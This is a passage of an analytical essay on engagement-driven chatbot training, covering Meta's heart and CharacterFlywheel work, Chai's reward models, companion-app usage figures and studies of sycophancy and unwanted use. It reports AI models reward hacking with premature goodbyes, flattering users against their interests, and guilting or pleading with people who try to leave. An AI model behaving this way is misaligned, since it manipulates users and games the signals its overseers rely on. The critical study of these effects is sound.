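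| Reaction on the first day | Odds ratio for a rise of 10 percentage points | Retention, if it would otherwise be 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

(The 30% is invented, to show what the ratios mean.)

Meta chose hearts partly because they had the strongest positive correlation with retention, but the relationship is weak. In the example, a user's chance of staying is less than two percentage points higher when the share of answers they give a heart is 10 points higher. For someone who received ten answers on the first day, that means giving a heart to one more of them, which is a very large increase for a reaction that users give to only about 0.1% of messages.

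The correlation also doesn't show that hearts cause people to stay. People who send hearts may be people who already like chatbots. If so, an assistant that earned more hearts by changing its tone might not keep more users. Han and colleagues could have checked this in their A/B test, but they report its effect on hearts and not on retention.

Meta's researchers trained on heart reactions instead of retention, which they warn can be much harder to predict. This is the clearest published case of a company choosing a training signal partly because it predicted a usage metric.

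### A model that predicts hearts

The engineers trained a reward model on a million answers from real conversations. They included far more answers with hearts than occur naturally, so that 10% of the answers had one. The model takes up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the assistant's answer, and estimates the probability that the answer would get a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

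The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so the engineers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

Han and colleagues next checked whether the reward model could predict how real users would react to a new version of the assistant. They took ten earlier versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, and computed each version's average score on 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these scores and the changes in hearts during past A/B tests was 0.95. The researchers therefore recommend using the score to decide which versions to release, together with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They don't describe any release that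 Meta blocked because of its score.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

For the main experiment, the engineers trained three versions of the assistant from the same starting model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each version learned from three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four answers, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, while helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.

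| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The hearts come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. The aggressive version's gain is much larger than chance would produce. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and hearts.

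Only the weight on hearts differed, so this experiment isolates the effect of a user-feedback reward, which OpenAI's rollback could not do. The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. When a user thanked the chatbot, the baseline reply wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a reply that scored higher for hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

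The engineers report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because a reward model's score has no natural zero. On the usual scale for such models, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. The loss of helpfulness was therefore modest, at least as measured by the reward model.

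Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions. The rise was no larger at the higher weight, which makes it harder to attribute to hearts, though the engineers did find that the rewards for hearts and safety tended to conflict.

The aggressive version also learned to end conversations that users had not finished, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often send a heart to the last message of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. One user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure.

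The goodbyes would probably have shortened conversations. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A company trying to increase time spent would want the opposite, so training on user reactions does not always produce an assistant that tries to keep people talking. The effect depends on when people react. If they tend to react as they leave, the assistant may learn to end conversations.

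Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. They suggested that future training could reward an answer for its likelihood of getting a heart only when it also scores well for helpfulness, so that training would reward a goodbye only when the conversation was really over.

### Breadth and depth

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of a second Meta team, whose explicit aim was to raise engagement. The team trained the model behind AI characters that people create, share and chat with on Meta's apps. It built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the spring of 2025. Nie and colleagues write that, unlike models built for practical tasks, their models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics".

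They measured engagement in two ways:

Breadth = (1/n) × Σ (days on which user *i* was active ÷ days in the test)

Depth = Σ Sᵢ ÷ Σ Aᵢ

Here n is the number of users in the group, and Σ is the sum over all of them. Sᵢ is user *i*'s total activity during the test, such as the number of messages sent. Aᵢ is 1 if the user was active at all and 0 otherwise. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product, and depth is the average activity among those who used it at least once.

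Suppose five people take part in a seven-day test.

| User | Days active | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 70 |
| B | 4 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The average of 7/7, 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 0 is 40%, so breadth is 40%. The five people have 14 active days in total, or an average of two daily active users, which is also 40% of the group. Breadth always equals the average number of daily active users divided by the size of the group, so an 8.8% gain in breadth is an 8.8% gain in daily active users among the people in the test.

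Depth in the example is 100 messages divided by four active users, or 25. Suppose a new version leads E to send one message on one day and changes nothing else. Breadth rises by 7%, but depth falls by 19%, to 20.2, because E now counts in the average. A version that drove away casual users could raise depth even if nobody sent more messages. Depth is easier to interpret when breadth has not fallen.

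### The training cycle

Each new version started from people's conversations with an earlier one. The engineers filtered these for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and capped each character at 3% of the sample. Annotators then read a character's description and part of a conversation, and chose the more engaging of two replies. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.

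The engineers trained a preference model on the annotators' choices and used its scores as the main reward. They also trained smaller models to predict whether a user would respond to a reply by sending another message within ten minutes, reacting with a heart or a thumb, or writing feedback.

Next, candidate models wrote several replies to recent user messages, and the engineers trained the new version to imitate the best-scoring ones. Their ranking also used predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. After some smaller fixes for safety and style, they moved to reinforcement learning, in which the new version wrote its own replies and learned from the preference model's scores.

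Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user behavior were too easy to exploit to be a direct reward in reinforcement learning, so they used predicted continuation only to select training data. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where the engineers also found a lot of flattery, and they likened the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to write at length instead of asking what the user meant.

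This makes the process less crude than training a chatbot to keep people typing, but engagement still guided it at every stage. Annotators judged which reply was more engaging, and engineers used A/B tests to make some training choices. For example, they switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it raised engagement in tests, including a 1.5% gain in breadth over the old one.

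### Eight releases and one failure

After the launch, the team tested each new version for seven days, typically giving 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. It treated changes in breadth and depth as the main signs of success. The last two columns of the table give the share of prompts on which the preference model ranked the new version's reply above the old one's.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on users' prompts | Preferred on internal prompts |
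|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

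Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and version 13 had the largest gain in depth, 19.4%. If depth counts messages, version 13's active users sent about a fifth more messages than they would have before. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but breadth fell slightly in version 8, so their results support only six. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both measures by clearly more than chance would produce.

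If every gain had lasted and each version had built on the one before, the eight releases would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. These totals are probably too high, because a week is too short to show whether people lose interest once they get used to a new version. It is also too short to show whether the heaviest users end up better or worse off.

Some of the gains came from pictures rather than a better conversational manner. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, and version 10 let the model send them unasked when it predicted that they would enrich the conversation. The engineers attribute version 10's gain mainly to these unrequested pictures.

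Version 12 failed even though the preference model chose its replies 71% of the time on users' prompts, the highest figure for any version. Real users came back no more often, and those who used it were 2.9% less active. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. The preference model had learned from a limited sample of conversations, and reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot toward unusual replies for which the model's scores were unreliable. The engineers should have taken warning from a second test, in which the preference model chose the old version's replies more often on prompts from internal testers.

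They also blame too many emojis, but that evidence is confusing. They describe a sharp increase around versions 11 and 12 in the main text, but report in the appendix that about 17% of version 12's replies contained emojis, compared with 28% of the first version's.

The team adopted a rule that the preference model should not favor a new version more than 65% of the time. According to Nie and colleagues, versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit and engagement recovered. But version 14 scored 68% on users' prompts and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did very well. Version 12 scored 71% on one set of prompts and 44% on the other, and this wide gap distinguishes it from the successful versions much better than its high score does.

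The failure illustrates Goodhart's law with two proxies in a row. The team used the preference model's score as a proxy for engagement, and the A/B test showed when the score stopped tracking it. Nothing in the process would have detected a similar gap between engagement and the user's interests, because none of the metrics the team lists measures sycophancy or how users fared.

### Following instructions

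The engineers cite better instruction following as evidence that a company can optimize for engagement without giving up other qualities. On IFEval, a standard test, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

Most of this improvement came before the public launch. Version 7, the last one before it, had already reached 84.8% on IFEval, with a violation rate of 7.5%. Those gains therefore can't have come from training on public users' behavior. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop in violations to the annotators, who marked and corrected replies that broke character. This explanation seems more plausible.

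The rise on IFEval was also largely a recovery. The Llama model that the team started from scored 87.5%, version 2 scored 59.2%, and later versions regained most of the lost ability to follow instructions. Other abilities did not fully return. The starting model scored 68.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and version 14 scored 58.7%. The score on a test of basic programming fell from 86.0% to 55.8%. People who chat with a fictional character may never notice these losses, but the same losses would matter a great deal in a general assistant.

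### From the papers to the earnings calls

Neither paper mentions investors. Nie and colleagues cite the millions of people who use Character.ai, Replika and similar products as evidence of demand, which suggests competition as a motive. Han and colleagues write about giving users what they prefer. Connecting this work to the earnings calls requires inferring that Meta's managers wanted higher chatbot usage partly because of investors and that they passed this aim on to the engineers, and no public document establishes either point.

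The measures match closely. Breadth is a form of daily active users, and on the July call Zuckerberg reported growth in the number of people who used Meta AI each day. But under the SEC's guidance on metrics, the measures would probably match even if investors had no influence.

The products match less well, because only the work on hearts concerns Meta AI, and it is unclear whether Meta's figures for the assistant include conversations with user-made characters. Both projects also used Llama 3 models, and Meta has since rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark. There is no public evidence that Meta trained the new model to earn hearts.

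There is better evidence that results pass in the other direction, from product teams to investors. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that Muse Wonder, a newer model, had improved Muse's quality and, according to 东方财富网's translation, its engagement and retention. Somebody at Meta had evidently compared usage with and without the new model, and the result was good enough to include in his prepared remarks. Engineers who know that such results may reach investors have a reason to produce more of them, but this is also an inference.

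As with Facebook's feed, advertising gives Meta a motive that doesn't depend on the share price. Susan Li, the finance chief, told analysts in July that revenue depends on two things, "engaging experiences" and how well Meta makes money from that engagement. Muse may give Meta different incentives. According to 东方财富网's translation, Zuckerberg planned to let most people use it for free, charge merchants a commission on the purchases it arranges, and sell subscriptions to people who need more computing power. More than a quarter of Muse users already shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. A commission gives Meta less reason to prolong a conversation, but it also gives Meta a reason to have the agent recommend purchases.

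## Companion apps and the pursuit of longer conversations

A person who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula usually wants to get the formula and leave. People open companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Talkie because they want to talk to a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. If they stay for an hour, the app may be giving them what they came for. Time spent is therefore a more reasonable proxy for how well these products serve their users than it is for a general assistant. It is still easy to inflate, because the app writes half of the conversation and can write replies that prolong it.

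### Learning from the next message

The company behind the companion app Chai published a simpler method of training chatbots for engagement than the one Meta's engineers described three years later for AI characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They consider engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot.

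To train a reward model, Chai needed to know which replies users found engaging. Paying annotators to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so the engineers inferred engagement from what users did. Under the continuation label, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least a certain number of messages. When that number was two, the last two replies in every conversation counted as unengaging. Under the retry label, a reply counted as unengaging if the user pressed the button for a different one. The engineers also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. But 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

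Chai's chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model that the company had tuned on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. For each user message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai did not train the chatbot on these scores, but users got different replies as soon as the company switched the reward model on.

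Chai ran A/B tests comparing the same chatbot with and without a reward model. Reward models trained on 12 million replies lengthened the average conversation by 51% with the continuation label and 21% with the retry label. In a longer test, Chai gave each version its own group of new users and followed them for 30 days. The gains in conversation length were smaller in that test.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies retried | Day-30 retention |
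|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

(These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, predicting both would have raised that to 13%.)

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real. One plausible reason for the gap is that people may answer a reply just because it ends with a question, whereas asking for a different reply clearly shows dissatisfaction. A company that had promised its investors longer sessions would have chosen to predict only whether users continue the conversation, while one that had promised retention would also have predicted whether they ask for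 a different reply.

This study is strong evidence of usage data as a training signal, because the engineers trained a model on whether people kept talking and then measured the effect of using it. The smaller differences deserve less weight because the paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some results should be. None of its metrics measures how users fared. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as a metric that companies often aim to optimize, but don't mention investors. They planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on new conversations, a cycle much like the one Meta later built.

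### What investors and the press heard

Talkie and its Chinese sister app, Xingye, belong to MiniMax, a Shanghai company that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its draft prospectus gives these figures for the two apps together:

| | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly active users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| New users | 10.4 million | 85.6 million | 51.0 million |
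| Paying users | 120,000 | 586,000 | 1.39 million |
| Average spending per paying user | $6 | $8 | $5 |
| Revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |
| Share of revenue from ads | 0% | 75% | 60% |

MiniMax was losing money and couldn't meet the exchange's usual financial tests, so it applied to list under separate rules for specialist technology companies. User numbers were another way to show demand. In its prospectus, MiniMax presented the growth in monthly and paying users across its apps as "early monetization traction" and said it expected better models to attract more people without heavy spending on promotion. It also told investors that it expected advertising to keep contributing revenue as "our user base and engagement levels expand".

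The same figures suggest that many people soon stopped using Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax added 51 million new users in nine months, yet the average number of monthly users was only about 5 million higher than in 2024. MiniMax counts app users by device, so someone who buys a new phone can count as a new user. Revenue per user also fell, since monthly users rose 62% from the same nine months of 2024 while revenue rose 39%. Subscription revenue more than doubled, but advertising revenue grew only 13%.

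After the listing, MiniMax put more emphasis on tokens, the pieces of text that business customers pay for. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reported that daily token use of its main text models had grown more than sixfold between December and February. In the first half of 2026, services for businesses and developers brought in 63% of revenue, up from 30% a year earlier. Huxiu's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026) describes consumer apps as a hard business, with fierce competition and users who switch easily.

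卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* reports that MiniMax still credited higher user engagement with part of the growth in its consumer apps, whose revenue doubled. The shares were up 3.6% by midday after the results, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). Total revenue had nearly quadrupled, so the rise in the share price doesn't show that investors preferred token metrics to user metrics.

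Character.ai's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting with its characters, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The article compares this with 70 minutes for Instagram, 84 for YouTube and 95 for TikTok. This comparison helps a company argue that chatbots can compete with social media for people's attention and the advertising that comes with it. Character.ai began selling ads in 2024, according to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies.

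Sacra reports an average of 75 minutes of use a day and 20 million monthly users as of early 2024. A later article in The Decoder also cites 20 million monthly users. If the number of users had stopped growing, minutes were the more flattering figure to publicize. An average is also a poor guide to the typical user. If one user in five spends five hours a day on the app and the rest spend 25 minutes, the average is 80 minutes.

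Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, offers companion characters as well as ordinary question answering. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX, which owns both, reported about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X, of whom about 117 million used Grok. SpaceX argued that owning the computing power, the model and the live data from X gives it an advantage. Social Media Today noted that X had claimed 600 million monthly users for the previous two years. False figures in a prospectus carry serious legal risk, which may explain the lower number.

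Far fewer people paid. Chowdhry's *SpaceX* puts premium subscribers at about 1.9 million and 2025 revenue from Grok and X subscriptions at about $365 million. The 117 million figure doesn't show how many people use Grok for companionship, because someone who asks it to explain a post counts the same as someone who talks to a companion every night.

### After the goodbye

Usage totals don't reveal what an app does to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how apps respond when a user says goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest ones. Users, especially the most engaged, therefore often warn an app that they are about to leave.

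The researchers audited six popular apps. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell. Two of the researchers checked the companions' replies to the farewells for six tactics, such as guilt, pressure to respond and hints that the user would miss something.

| App | Manipulative answers to a farewell |
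|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it had no ads or premium add-ons at the time. De Freitas and colleagues see Flourish as support for the idea that a company's aims affect how its app behaves, though one app is thin evidence. Their abstract gives a rate of 37% for "1,200 real farewells", but that average leaves out Flourish. Including it lowers the rate to 31%. The researchers also wrote the farewells themselves rather than taking them from actual users.

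Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five commercial apps in the table, which is surprising given how it labels training data. Its continuation label marks a reply as a success if the user sends another message, so "Wait, one more thing" would succeed more often than "Good night." Chai may have changed its method by 2025, or its chatbot may rarely have written manipulative farewells for the reward model to choose from. Meta's assistant, which was trained on heart reactions, had instead learned to say goodbye too early.

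The audit shows what users are likely to encounter, but not why they encounter it. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so a jealous vampire who begs the user to stay may just be in character. A friend might also say some of the messages they classified as manipulative, such as "You're leaving already?"

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six answers, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

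| Answer to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intent to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads with the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

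All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The headline increase of up to 14 times fits the number of messages, which started from an average of less than one. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, an increase of 82 seconds.

Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing made them more curious but didn't increase their enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes as after 15. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing in the first experiment. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were being polite. For example, one participant whose arm Jessie had grabbed offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

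The pleading and the grabbed arm made people much more likely to say they would quit the app. The hint about one more thing prolonged chats the most and had no detectable effect on the wish to quit, so a team that compared these farewells in a short A/B test would probably keep the hint. But the quitting scores come from people imagining an app they had never used. Nobody in the study received such hints every night for months, so the study doesn't show whether they would eventually drive real users away.

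### When longer is better

Companion companies can argue that they deserve no more blame for long conversations than a novelist does for a book that readers can't put down. Irvine and colleagues argue that people continue a conversation because they enjoy it. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported something like grief, which suggests that the conversations had mattered to them but could also be a sign of dependence. A lonely person who talks to a character for 80 minutes may be better off than if they had watched television.

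This defense is convincing for time that people meant to spend, but much weaker for the minute and a half after they say goodbye, when most of those who keep writing are still trying to leave. Total minutes and averages like Character.ai's include both. Chai's results also weaken the defense, because if longer conversations simply meant more enjoyment, the version that produced the longest ones should have been better at bringing people back. Even good retention wouldn't show whether heavy use leaves people less lonely, which researchers can test more directly in randomized trials.

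### The FTC's questions

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the owner of Character.ai), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they "monetize user engagement", how they develop and approve characters, and what they do to limit harm to children. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the orders also required detailed data on engagement and internal governance.

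The answers to the FTC's orders could include internal targets and launch decisions that outsiders rarely see. The FTC issued the orders under a power meant for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. DLA Piper warned that agency staff often need years to collect the information, write a report and get approval to publish it. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings yet.

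Even a thorough report might miss some of the most relevant companies. Of the five apps that used manipulative farewells in the audit, only Character.ai belongs to a company on the FTC's list. The owners of PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps that used them most often, are not on it.

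## Experiments on whether people return to the assistant that helps them

Companies that report usage generally assume that people return to a product because it helped them. OpenAI has called return visits a sign of usefulness, and Meta's engineers treated retention as evidence of satisfaction when they chose to train on heart reactions. Researchers have since tested parts of this assumption on assistants, mostly by asking people whether they would return instead of observing whether they did.

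### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who found no trash cans in a park asked whether it was okay to hang their trash on a tree. The top-voted answer on Reddit explained that the lack of cans was deliberate and that visitors should take their trash with them. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of cans "unfortunate".

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) compared the answers of 11 models with answers from people. On requests for general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had found the user at fault, and endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest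 acts. The researchers' headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three gaps in percentage points.

The advice questions are the best evidence of the three because they include a human rate for comparison, but the rate covers only answers that clearly took a side, which for the median model meant 885 of 3,027 questions. The Reddit disputes are weaker evidence. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, each model had to output one of two verdicts, so a model that chose at random would have sided with the user half the time. Disputes in which the community had backed the user would help distinguish flattery from poor judgment.

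Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight rounds talking with one of two versions of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past.

| Effect of a supportive answer, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
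|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who discussed their own conflicts with the supportive version were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends, and they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

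For at least one kind of request, these results contradict the assumption behind usage metrics, but they probably exaggerate how much people prefer flattery. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked the scolding, and a tactful assistant that explained the other person's point of view might have led to as many return visits. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval.

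It is also unclear how many participants in the live chat owed anyone an apology, since the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. No participant had a chance to find out how the advice worked. A user who follows flattering advice and loses a friend might think less of the assistant or blame the friend.

One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied the tone, with half of the replies sounding like a close friend and half like a machine. Tone made no detectable difference to whether people said they would return, but whether the reply agreed with them did. This result is slightly at odds with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's warmer personality had revived its growth, although a single written reply is a weak test of personality.

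### Using more and gaining less

The participants who received flattering advice thought it was good. People also keep using products they know are wasting their time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who absentmindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

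In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. An item could also be a chatbot's reply. The user has two selves. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the product and knows when it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if that item appeals to it, the user takes another one even if the thoughtful self would rather stop.

The model has four quantities:

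- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", from a British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session has two phases. It begins with the items that the thoughtful self wants, on average 1/(1 − q) of them, each with a net value of v − W. Then the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps getting hooked, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) items. These items are worth nothing to the thoughtful self, and each one costs the user W. Therefore:

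Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q starts at 0.8. A company tries three increasingly moreish versions of its product. It also tries a version that holds the thoughtful self's interest for longer, with q at 6/7.

| Version | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
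|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more moreish | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

As p rises from 0 to 2/3, sessions become 40% longer while the benefit falls by 80%. The user keeps coming back because each visit is still worth slightly more than staying away, so retention would look fine too. When p reaches 3/4, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and point out that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the heaviest users. A company that looks only at session length can't distinguish the last version from the moreish version that also produces seven items per session, even though the last version is worth seven times as much to the user.

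The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it uses people's behavior to infer what they want.

If content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, use and benefit rise together up to a point, then diverge. The model also assumes that users correctly judge what a typical visit is worth to them, which flattery makes less likely. Flattery also makes satisfaction surveys less useful, since Cheng's participants rated the flattering answers more highly.

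In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users to estimate how much social media use is unwanted. People who could set limits on their own future use spent about 16% less time on the apps in the study, although nobody paid them to cut back. Other participants received temporary payments to use the apps less and kept using them less after the payments ended, which suggests that part of the use was habit. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

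That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the response to voluntary limits is hard to explain if people were already spending exactly as much time as they wanted. The figure may not apply to general assistants, but companion apps are more like social media. When people in the farewell study stayed another minute and a half after saying goodbye, they were arguably in the second phase of Kleinberg's model. An assistant company could run a similar experiment by letting users set a daily limit and counting how many do.

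### Four weeks of conversation

OpenAI and MIT ran the largest early trial of how regular chatbot use affects people, and it led the researchers to suggest break reminders. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

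In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. OpenAI makes stronger claims in its own summary of the research. It links personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence at moderate use, and says non-personal conversations tend to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. Because the assigned conditions had no significant effects, these patterns are best treated as tentative.

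The trial's result for heavy users, which critics of engagement usually cite, doesn't show that heavy use harmed anybody, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Lonely people may use it more. Li, Ngo and colleagues surveyed 168 ChatGPT users and analyzed 19,930 of their messages. People with an anxious attachment style, who tend to worry about their relationships, engaged with ChatGPT more emotionally and trusted it more. If such people were also lonelier to begin with, heavy use and loneliness could be correlated even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Still, the trial doesn't support presenting a company's heaviest users as the ones it has helped most.

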